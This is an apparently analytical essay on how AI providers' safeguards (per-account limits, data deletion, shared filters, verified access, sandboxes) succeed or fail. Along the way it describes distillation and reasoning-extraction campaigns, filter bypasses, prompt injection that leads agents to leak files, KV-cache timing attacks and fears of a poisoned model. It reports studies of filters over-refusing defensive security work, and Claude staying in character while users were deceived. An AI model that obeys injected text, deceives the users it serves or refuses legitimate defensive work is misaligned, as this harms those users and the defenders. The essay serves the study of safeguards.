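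The best-documented cases involve distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Developers legitimately distill their own models, but competitors can also distill them covertly. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

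More campaigns followed. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reported Anthropic's first figures for Alibaba, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave later ones for Alibaba and several other companies. Dividing exchanges by accounts and days shows how little each account had to do:

| Campaign, according to Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
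|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 45 days | About 26 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

Moonshot's accounts averaged six requests a day. Even the highest average, 860 a day, is less than the lowest standard tier allowed per minute in November. Averages don't show busy hours, and the limits may have differed during the campaigns, but the request limit is very unlikely to have forced these companies to use so many accounts. Spending caps may have mattered more. To stay within a $500 monthly cap, an account making 860 exchanges a day would have to average under two cents per exchange.

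The companies also had simpler reasons to use many accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so they had to go through resellers anyway. Anthropic also bans the accounts it catches. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Outsiders can't easily check who was behind these accounts, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But if the accounts were linked, they show the weakness of per-account limits regardless of who was responsible.

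Anthropic found the links by looking across accounts. In DeepSeek's case, accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic also compared IP addresses, matched request metadata with the public profiles of laboratory staff, and heard from other companies that had seen the same actors. A single prompt asking for careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations of it, from hundreds of accounts targeting the same narrow skill, are evidence of a campaign. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

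Misusers' dispersal across many accounts plainly weakened any monitoring that looks at one account at a time. The limits did more harm than good only if they caused that dispersal and it made misuse harder to catch overall. It is doubtful that they caused it, because the bans and the regional block already gave misusers a reason to disperse. It is also doubtful that misuse became harder to catch overall, because thousands of coordinated accounts leave traces that a single account doesn't. The evidence therefore shows that the safeguard was weakened, but not that it became harmful. Removing the limits wouldn't bring misusers back to one account each, since they would still want to survive the next ban.

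There is a stronger case that the regional block has added harm. It created a market for resellers, and Anthropic reports that some of them save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them to AI companies. SenseTime bought such transcripts for its own distillation. According to the same report, MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect them. Most of the customers who lose their privacy this way were never the block's targets. But without the block, a distiller could buy access openly, so this market doesn't prove that the block does more harm than good.

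### One account with many actors

The same assumption can fail in the other direction. One account that Anthropic investigated turned out to be a reseller's relay used by more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In about an hour, one of them used it to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic's classifiers allowed it because the proposal concerned weakening a virus, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm. But an hour of one customer's work is a small part of a relay's total traffic, so the account's message volume didn't show which customers deserved attention.

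Theft also puts two actors behind one account. Criminals whom Anthropic connects to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The thief benefits from the owner's good record. New customers start with lower limits as a protection against fraud, so an established customer's key is presumably worth more than a new account. The lower limits may therefore make theft more rewarding, though nobody has shown that they do.

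Agents can also act under someone else's identity. Wijk and colleagues found that during the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran code in a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company. The agents got in by hacking that customer and didn't compromise Modal's own infrastructure. The wall between Modal's customers held, but it couldn't have shown Modal who was using that customer's machine, just as a shared credential hid individual agents on OpenAI's package mirror.

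AI-run espionage is a harder case for limits based on volume. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group's operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. By September 2026, Anthropic was finding the same methods among every kind of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One group, which it links to Russian state espionage, had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a single government authority in North Africa.

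A software company that tests and rebuilds its product all day may send just as many requests. The espionage was dangerous because of its purpose and targets, which a request counter doesn't measure. A limit still slows such a campaign if the attackers have few accounts, but it does very little to help detect one.

### When a limit stops the wrong work

A limit that makes a person wait for an answer may stop an agent halfway through changing something. Once an organisation reaches Anthropic's monthly spending cap, its requests fail until the first day of the next month unless it obtains a higher limit. An agent that was converting a database on the 15th could leave it half converted for two weeks. The error has the same general type as an ordinary rate-limit error, and a program that simply retries will keep failing until access resumes. A program can tell the two errors apart by a separate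 code in the message, which also gives the date when access resumes.

Because the limits cover a whole organisation, one runaway agent can also use up everyone else's allowance. If the company runs a monitoring model through the same account, the monitor could stop working just when an agent is misbehaving. Customers can prevent this by setting separate limits for each part of their organisation, and they can protect databases by having agents work on a copy. Both dangers are inferred from the published rules, not from recorded accidents. They resemble the hypothetical cut-off that interrupted overnight jobs, where the outcome depended on how much harm a half-finished job did.

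A usage limit got in the way of a real investigation. During their six days at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues needed AI models to read 1.2 million message board entries and the agents' transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. Their limit started at 40 million tokens a minute, and OpenAI raised it to 180 million for their second visit and 400 million for their third. The analysis used about $400,000 of free credits.

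Suppose the roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, or 6.5 billion in all. Reading them once would take 11 hours at 10 million tokens a minute, the highest standard input limit Anthropic publishes for its own models. It would take under three hours at 40 million and about 16 minutes at 400 million. Investigators need many passes because each new question may require rereading the transcripts, so a lower limit means they can ask fewer questions. An outside team on Anthropic's highest standard tier would also have reached the $200,000 monthly cap halfway through. The comparison is rough, since the companies count usage differently.

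For these three researchers, the limit prevented essentially no misuse and would have kept them from doing most of their analysis. This is inversion, though it affected very few people, and OpenAI fixed it by making an exception. OpenAI also had to give them a version of its model without the cybersecurity classifiers, which had obstructed their work at first. The researchers praised OpenAI's cooperation, but the company still controlled how fast the people investigating it could read. A less willing company could have cited its standard limits as a reason to refuse.

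### What separation and deletion hide

Walls between customers prevent serious harm. Anthropic's chat service, for example, runs each session's code in a temporary container, partly to protect Anthropic's customers from one another. Many business customers also want the provider to delete their requests quickly, and some services offer *zero data retention*, under which the provider doesn't keep requests and answers once it has handled them. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can later compare that request with many others.

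Some misuse is invisible without that comparison. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese studio was running more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed that the studio was deceiving users into paying. In a few sampled cases, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character.

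In another of Anthropic's cases, its biology classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application. The proposed work, at a military research institute, was to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide the content of their requests. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator was back within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero retention.

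The classifier had worked on every exchange connected with the original request, even without records. But the lack of records made it impossible to see what else the platform's customers were doing. Anthropic concludes that offering advanced biology safely requires evidence about who the customer is and at least basic records of use.

Yet the same report shows why people want their records deleted. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. From that traffic, Anthropic's investigators could describe a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who was analysing camera footage of one person's movements. They could also see working passwords for a Russian government database and internal code from several Chinese companies. None of these users had chosen to deal with Anthropic, and some presumably did not know it could read their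 work.

Stored data attracts thieves too. A ShinyHunters affiliate broke into one software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. An AI provider that keeps everyone's prompts is a similar target. Deleting prompts therefore prevents some harm from theft but hides some misuse, and nobody has measured both effects. The chikungunya case shows that zero retention makes misuse harder to detect, but not that it does more harm than good.

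A provider could keep only the requests that a classifier flagged, or it could keep the time, origin and general pattern of each request and delete the text. Anthropic already uses such details to identify resellers' accounts. They are less intrusive than full conversations and work well for detecting coordinated accounts, because the pattern of requests reveals the campaign, but they wouldn't show what a virologist was planning. Anthropic's argument for keeping records is strongest in a few dangerous fields such as virology, and much weaker for an accounting firm's prompts.

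### Leaks through a shared cache

Walls between customers can also leak through a feature unrelated to security. Before a model answers, it computes intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token in the prompt. The same opening text always produces the same results, so a server can store them in a *KV cache* and reuse them for the next prompt that begins the same way. This saves a lot of computation when thousands of requests start with the same long instructions.

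*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains why sharing it is risky. The server divides a prompt into blocks of equal length and gives each block a fingerprint that also depends on the blocks before it:

h₀ = H(block₀), hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, blockⱼ)

Here *H* is a hash function, which turns text into a short code. The server looks for the longest run of matching fingerprints from the start of the prompt and reuses the values stored for them. The fingerprint doesn't include who sent the text. If one customer's prompt begins with the same text as another's recent prompt, the answer starts sooner, and the shorter delay reveals that somebody else sent those words.

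Matching block by block makes guessing much easier. Suppose a confidential prompt fills three blocks, with 1,000 plausible versions of each. Guessing the whole prompt at once could take a billion attempts, but if a faster answer confirms each block separately, 3,000 are enough. Real prompts are rarely so predictable, and network delays blur the timing, so the danger is greatest for text that follows a standard form, such as a template with a name in it. A rate limit slows the guessing from one account, but the cache doesn't distinguish between accounts, so an attacker can combine guesses from many of them.

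Research on these leaks grew quickly in 2025. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) cites attack studies with titles such as *I Know What You Asked* and *The early bird catches the leak*. Researchers have shown that the channel exists, but this does not establish that criminals use it against paying customers.

Including the customer's identity in the fingerprint would prevent customers from matching each other's text. But if 1,000 customers begin with the same 2,000-token instructions, the servers would have to process two million tokens instead of 2,000. Selective sharing is a compromise that keeps common material in a shared cache and private material out of it, which requires deciding correctly what is private. The shared cache weakens the separation that customers think they have, but this isn't a case of a safeguard turning harmful, because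 the cache isn't a safeguard.

### One filter for everybody

Providers usually apply the same filters to all customers, so a weakness found from one account works from every other. Anthropic describes an AI company that sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's defences stopped the vast majority, but the company then used the few techniques that had worked in a much larger campaign. If a filter stops 99.9% of techniques, 12,000 attempts still yield about a dozen that succeed. The attacker then uses only those dozen, so the 99.9% rate no longer applies to its requests.

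When customers share a filter, one repair protects everyone at once. If each customer had a separate filter, many of those filters would be old or badly configured. A shared filter that fails is still better than none, provided the company notices and repairs it quickly.

False alarms also affect everyone. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newer defences wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, and that customers may be charged for blocked requests. If each request carried an independent 0.1% risk, a person who asks 20 questions would have about a 2% chance of at least one false block, and an agent that makes 1,000 requests in a single job would have a 63% chance. In practice the risk is lower than that and probably concentrated among customers whose work resembles distillation. Still, because agents can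 make many more requests than chat users, an error rate chosen with chat users in mind needs checking again for agents.

### Making accounts costly again

Providers have mostly responded by trying to repair the three assumptions. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together, instead of banning them one by one. When it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require users to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. It also shares technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers. Classifiers look for extraction attempts instead of treating volume as the sign of danger. Verified access for trusted users, which Anthropic favours for biology, takes the same idea further.

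Other changes make stolen answers less useful. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Since Fable 5.1, new accounts on Anthropic's API also can't edit the earlier parts of a conversation that Claude's reasoning depended on. Such edits had been a common way to extract the reasoning.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that recent methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic calls this early evidence, and the estimate is its own measurement of campaigns that try to stay hidden. Even a 90 percent cut would be a large improvement on pursuing individual accounts. But Anthropic put Alibaba's campaign at over 151 million exchanges between May and July, and a campaign of that size would still collect about 15 million after a 90 percent cut, nearly as many as all three companies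 in the February report combined.

Identity checks make new accounts harder to get, but not prohibitively so. Within weeks of the ban in the chikungunya case, the platform's operator was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. The checks also require honest customers to hand over personal documents, which the provider must then protect.

Misusers can also switch to other models. When Claude would refuse a biology question, the chikungunya platform sent it to a more permissive model. Zhipu gave up on distilling Claude Fable's hacking skills because of that model's stronger safeguards, and Zhipu's employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model. The switch to the other company's model would count as a success in Anthropic's own figures, although that company then had to deal with the same campaign.

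## When do misuse filters hurt defenders more than attackers?

A misuse filter checks requests to a model, and often the model's answers, and blocks what looks dangerous. It assumes that dangerous content is a sign of dangerous intent and that a blocked user has no equally good tool available. The first assumption is weak in computer security, because people who clean up after a break-in have to study the attacker's commands and malicious files. Whether the second holds depends on what other models can do, which changes every few months.

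Anthropic's rules for the Fable 5 filter sort security requests into four groups. The filter is meant to block the two most dangerous groups, which include penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and writing ransomware. It lets through part of a third, low-risk group. It isn't meant to block the fourth, which includes log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to see how it works.

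Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this "safety margin" is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic expected the extra blocks to frustrate users, but they may do more serious harm to a company that is under attack.

### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

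When Hugging Face discovered the July 2026 break-in, it didn't know that the attackers were OpenAI's test agents. It wanted AI agents to analyse its full log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried leading models hosted by commercial providers. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests.

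Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Open-weight models are publicly released, so anyone can run them on their own machines. Hugging Face used the model to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys, all in hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, neither the attackers' data nor the credentials in the log left the company.

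Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports a stronger claim by the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue. He said that closed models from the leading American companies are dangerous to rely on during an attack because they may refuse to examine malicious code or flag the defender's account. Delangue's business is built on open models, and he has opposed policies that would restrict them. Hugging Face was more careful in its disclosure, writing, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

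The filters clearly failed here. Hugging Face didn't name the providers, but if the filters were Anthropic's, they failed by its own standard, since Anthropic lists incident response as benign. How much harm they did is less clear. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* says the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face doesn't report how long the switch took or whether the attackers gained anything from it.

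Hugging Face suspected that the attacker had used either a hosted model with its filters bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. OpenAI had actually switched off some of its models' safeguards for a test. The incident therefore shows how filters can hurt a defender, but not that ordinary criminals have an equally good model without filters.

### How often filters refuse defensive work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. They refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system against attack, 34.3% of those for malware analysis and 18.9% of those for incident response, but none for log analysis.

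Wording made a large difference to refusals. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. They also refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of prompts that didn't mention it. Removing the mention of authorisation from those prompts lowered refusals to 13.7%. Perhaps the models had learned that attackers often claim to be authorised. These rates are probably too high, because in a sample of 200 answers the automatic counter found refusals in 50% and human readers found them in 35%. The models are also old, so newer ones may refuse at different rates.

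Filters that rely on appearances can block harmless requests and allow harmful ones. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) found in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* that several models nearly always refused to attack a harmless practice server if it had the web address of a real organisation. Yet most models seldom refused when the target looked like a working website.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, gave ten current models 430 pieces of software with known flaws. For each piece, the models had to find and explain the flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write an exploit that uses the flaw to do damage. Security experts rated how much each proof of concept would help an attacker. The researchers counted all 430 explanations and the 157 least dangerous proofs of concept as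 safe, which made 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models, including a successor to the one Hugging Face used, refused at most ten of the 1,290 requests. They succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky requests the researchers could check. An attacker blocked by a closed model can therefore use a capable open-weight model for attacks on known flaws like these.

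Providers' filters, rather than the models themselves, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. Telling the model that the user worked in defence or had another legitimate purpose made little difference for three of the five models tested this way. It made Claude Opus 5.5 less likely to do safe work and GPT-5.6 Terra more likely to do risky work.

Two of the study's choices may make the filters look worse than they are in practice. First, it classed requests for proofs of concept as safe, though a cautious developer might reasonably want to block them. GPT-6 Astra refused only five of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw, and nearly all its other refusals of safe requests were for proofs of concept. Second, when the provider passed a request from Opus 5.5 to the weaker Opus 5, the study counted it as a refusal and stopped there, whereas a real user might have got a useful answer.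 Opus 5.5 had the highest refusal rate on safe requests, and almost all its refusals were of this kind.

Anthropic's own figure is much lower, but it covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Fable 5 switches to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. If the filter interrupted 4% of all sessions, and security staff accounted for 5% of sessions, it could interrupt up to 80% of theirs. One practitioner told SecurityBrief that routine defensive terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued flaw, often triggered the switch.

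### What each side can use instead

A filter's net effect depends on how many attackers and defenders it blocks, and on what each can use instead:

net effect = (attackers blocked × share with no equal alternative × harm of each attack) − (defenders blocked × share with no equal alternative × cost of each block)

Suppose that in one year a filter on a new model blocks 900 attackers, each of whom would do $50,000 of damage, and 6,000 defenders, each of whom would lose $1,000 worth of time. At first, 40% of the blocked attackers and all the blocked defenders have no equally good alternative. The filter therefore prevents 360 attacks that would have done $18 million of damage, while defenders lose $6 million worth of time.

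Then an open-weight model matches the filtered one. Only 5% of the blocked attackers still have no alternative, perhaps because they lack the skill to run the new model. Half the defenders still have none, because their employers forbid the new model or don't have the machines for it. The third row of the table adds a programme that exempts 80% of these remaining defenders from the filter and, optimistically, no attackers.

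| Situation | Harm prevented | Harm added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open-weight model is as good | $18 million | $6 million | +$12 million |
| An open-weight model has caught up | $2.25 million | $3 million | −$0.75 million |
| The same, with most stuck defenders exempted | $2.25 million | $0.6 million | +$1.65 million |

The filter blocks the same people in the first two rows, but it becomes harmful in the second. When half the defenders can't switch to an equal alternative, the filter becomes harmful once fewer than about 7% of blocked attackers lack one. If defenders could switch as easily as attackers, the filter would still have a net benefit of almost $2 million.

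Nobody has measured the real shares. Some attackers evidently see an advantage in hosted models, since state-backed spies used Claude in 2025 when open-weight models were already available. In June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. A filter is therefore most useful when it restricts access to abilities that only the newest models have. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, argued after the Hugging Face incident that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. His argument is right for tasks that both do equally well, but it doesn't justify removing the filter from everything else.

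Anthropic tightened its Fable 5 filter in June 2026 to block something other models could already do. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the filter and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. The US government responded by putting export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

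Anthropic tested weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them found the same flaws and could produce the exploit. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. On its own, the filter probably did more harm than good, because it did little to hinder attackers. But the government lifted the controls soon afterwards, and defenders were much better off with a stricter filter than with no access to the model.

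### Evidence that filters stop attacks

Anthropic found that its production filters would have blocked all three main incidents in which its models attacked real organisations during tests. A single flag is enough to end a session, and each filter flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript even when Anthropic scored the models' actions without the instructions. Many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the internet.

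These incidents are good evidence that filters detect hacking, and that a filter built to stop malicious users can also stop a reckless model. They give little reason to think filters can distinguish attackers from defenders, because the same filters would have stopped an authorised tester and nobody was trying to disguise the requests.

Making a filter more tolerant of legitimate work can also do harm, by letting attacks through. The checker in Claude Code's auto mode has instructions to allow intended hacking exercises. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that model's attack looked so much like an ordinary exercise.

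A filter can also trigger too late. Saebo and colleagues found 12 cases in which Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had left a working proof of concept or exploit in its files before the refusal, which an attacker could still use. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens before it was stopped, so a defender could lose a lot of work.

### Letting defenders through

Attackers can also claim to be defenders, so developers need better evidence than the user's word. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) suggests ignoring stated intent and judging a request by its technical content, including how much of an attack it would complete, how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. This should favour someone who wants to analyse a log. The paper acknowledges that an attacker can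 still split an attack into requests that each look harmless.

Verified access relies on who the user is. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, relaxes the filters at three levels:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
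| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised high-risk testing of critical infrastructure | Organisations | None |

Even two days is too long in an emergency, since OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters within hours. So a company must apply before it needs the access, and on some plans an administrator must then switch it on. Applicants must prove their identity, and organisations must meet security requirements such as replacing their access keys at least every seven days. Approved users may still face some blocks.

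Most members must also let Anthropic retain their data, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to hand over the attacker's files and perhaps working passwords. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a similar programme, with identity checks and a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the most trusted users. OpenAI may also restrict access for customers who don't let it keep records. Both providers accept some risk that an approved user, or someone who steals that user's account, will misuse the access.

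Routing a blocked request to a weaker model is quicker and requires no application, but the weaker model may not be good enough or may have its own filter. Fable 5 originally routed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which refused 93% of the less dangerous proofs of concept in Saebo and colleagues' study.

Developers can also give defenders a strong model's results without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool that scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The customer can't ask the model to write an exploit. This approach works well for routine jobs, but it helps an investigator with an unfamiliar log only if someone has already built a tool for that purpose.

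Hugging Face advises choosing and testing a capable local model before an incident. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack, agrees in an article for SANS, a security training organisation: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." No provider can lock a company out of a local model, and the evidence stays inside the company. But a local model needs suitable hardware and people who know how to run it. Hugging Face had both because hosting open-weight models is its business, but Cisco Talos points out that most organisations couldn't make the same switch at short notice.

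## What changes when a model runs where its developer cannot watch it?

A company that runs a model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did after the July break-in, can keep using it whatever the developer decides. But the developer can't see how the company uses the model, repair it remotely or switch it off. Account bans, updated filters and reviews of suspicious traffic each require at least one of these abilities.

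### Who can see, update and stop a model

Contracts differ, but the usual position is roughly this:

| Where the model runs | Who can see its use | Who can change it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer, unless it has agreed to keep no records | The developer | The developer |
| A customer's account with a cloud company | The customer, and the cloud company as far as the contract allows | The cloud company, with new versions from the developer | The customer or the cloud company |
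| A customer's offline or classified network | The customer | The customer, with new versions from the developer | The customer |
| The developer's servers, with the agent program on a user's computer | The user sees the agent's actions, and the developer sees its requests to the model | The developer | The user or the developer |
| Anywhere, from openly released weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

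The best public description of a model on a classified network is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which explains how Anthropic supplies Claude Gov, its models for national security users. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, automatic safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful use, and a usage policy that customers agree to. On Claude Gov, the automatic safeguards can't block anything and only record a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, so they help only if somebody in the government reads them. The usage policy is purely a contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

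In day-to-day use, a model on a classified network is closer to an open-weights model than to one Anthropic runs on its own service. The main difference from open weights is that Anthropic knows who the customer is and can refuse to supply the next version.

### Security software that can't see the agent

An agent can be hard to watch even on a user's own computer. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on each machine for signs of an attack. Claude Cowork confines its agent to a virtual machine with its own operating system, files and list of running programs. Security software outside the virtual machine detects it as a single program and can't inspect what runs inside.

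The virtual machine protects most of the computer well. Claude can reach only the folders that the user shares, and the user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine. But Claude can still damage or leak the files in those folders, as it did in PromptArmor's demonstration, and the company's own software can no longer monitor what it does with them.

Anthropic lets administrators export event logs, but only after the fact. If a company collects them once an hour, it learns of an event half an hour late on average. That may be soon enough to stop an agent working slowly through a folder, but not a single upload. Anthropic also warns that when hidden instructions in a tool's output have led an agent to leak data, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call." It therefore prefers to inspect tool output before the model reads it. Live monitoring by the customer's software might miss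 the same leak, because the agent is using access it was given.

Anthropic has since moved some of Cowork out of the virtual machine. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* reports that the part that directs the agent now runs directly on the user's computer, while the code that Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic did this mainly because Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It also moved locally installed tools outside, partly because they were hard to audit inside. The company's security software should be able to see more of these parts, but Claude's code remains hidden from it.

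This is a trade-off between two safeguards, and there is little sign that the virtual machine has become harmful. Without it, a hijacked agent could reach the whole computer, and the company would depend on its security software to detect the hijacking in time. The trade-off could be different for a company that keeps everything valuable in the shared folder.

### Tools that change after approval

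Agents often use remote tools, which run on somebody else's server. Suppose a user connects an agent to a service that searches documents. The user reads the description, tries a few searches and approves the tool. A month later, the tool's owner changes the code on the server so that the tool keeps a copy of every document it handles. Nothing has changed on the user's computer, so no new approval prompt appears, and the agent keeps using the tool even though the user approved only its earlier behavior.

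The agent's software could compare the tool's current description with the approved one and ask for approval again if they differ. But the tool's owner can change the code without changing the description. A locally installed tool doesn't have this problem, because the user can read its code and keep it at one version.

Anthropic continually reviews the remote tools in its own directory and advises users to treat all others as untrusted. It suggests first trying those tools on fake data, in a setting where a malicious tool could do little damage. A trial has the same weakness as the original approval, since it shows only how the tool behaved that day. Limits on access still apply after a tool changes, so the tool cannot make an agent overwrite a database that the agent can only read.

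Keeping a local tool at one version also has drawbacks. The user misses security fixes until somebody installs them, and the tool can still deliver dangerous material. In Anthropic's example, a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can pass every malware check and still load a file with hidden instructions into the model's context.

If a tool changes after a user approves it, the approval has little value, but the change alone doesn't make the approval harmful. The approval adds harm if it persuaded the user to share documents they would otherwise have withheld.

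### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic centred on a similar fear, that a supplier might alter a product its customer had come to depend on. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the terms of use allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted a contract for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two bans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

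On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, which he did formally on 3 March. According to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, no American company had received such a designation before.

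The Pentagon's case came mostly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He noted that the company could change the model's guardrails and weights, and that an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Michael later added that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two bans, but only if officials called for permission in real time.

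That last point is the Pentagon's best, because a commander who has to phone a supplier during an operation depends on that supplier, whether or not it can switch anything off. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of vital AI creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

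Anthropic replied that it had no such power over a model already in use. It told the appeals court that it loses access to Claude once the Pentagon deploys it, Miller and Swift (2026) report in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*. The evidence in the California case supports this. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or read the Pentagon's prompts. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

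The government soon changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" version.

The fear of a poisoned version is harder to dismiss. Nobody can read a model's weights the way people read the code of an ordinary local tool, and a test shows only how the model responds to the prompts the testers chose. A hidden change could therefore survive the Pentagon's checks. The same is true of every supplier's models, however. Because the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, it could argue only about whether Anthropic was trustworthy.

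### Two courts and two laws

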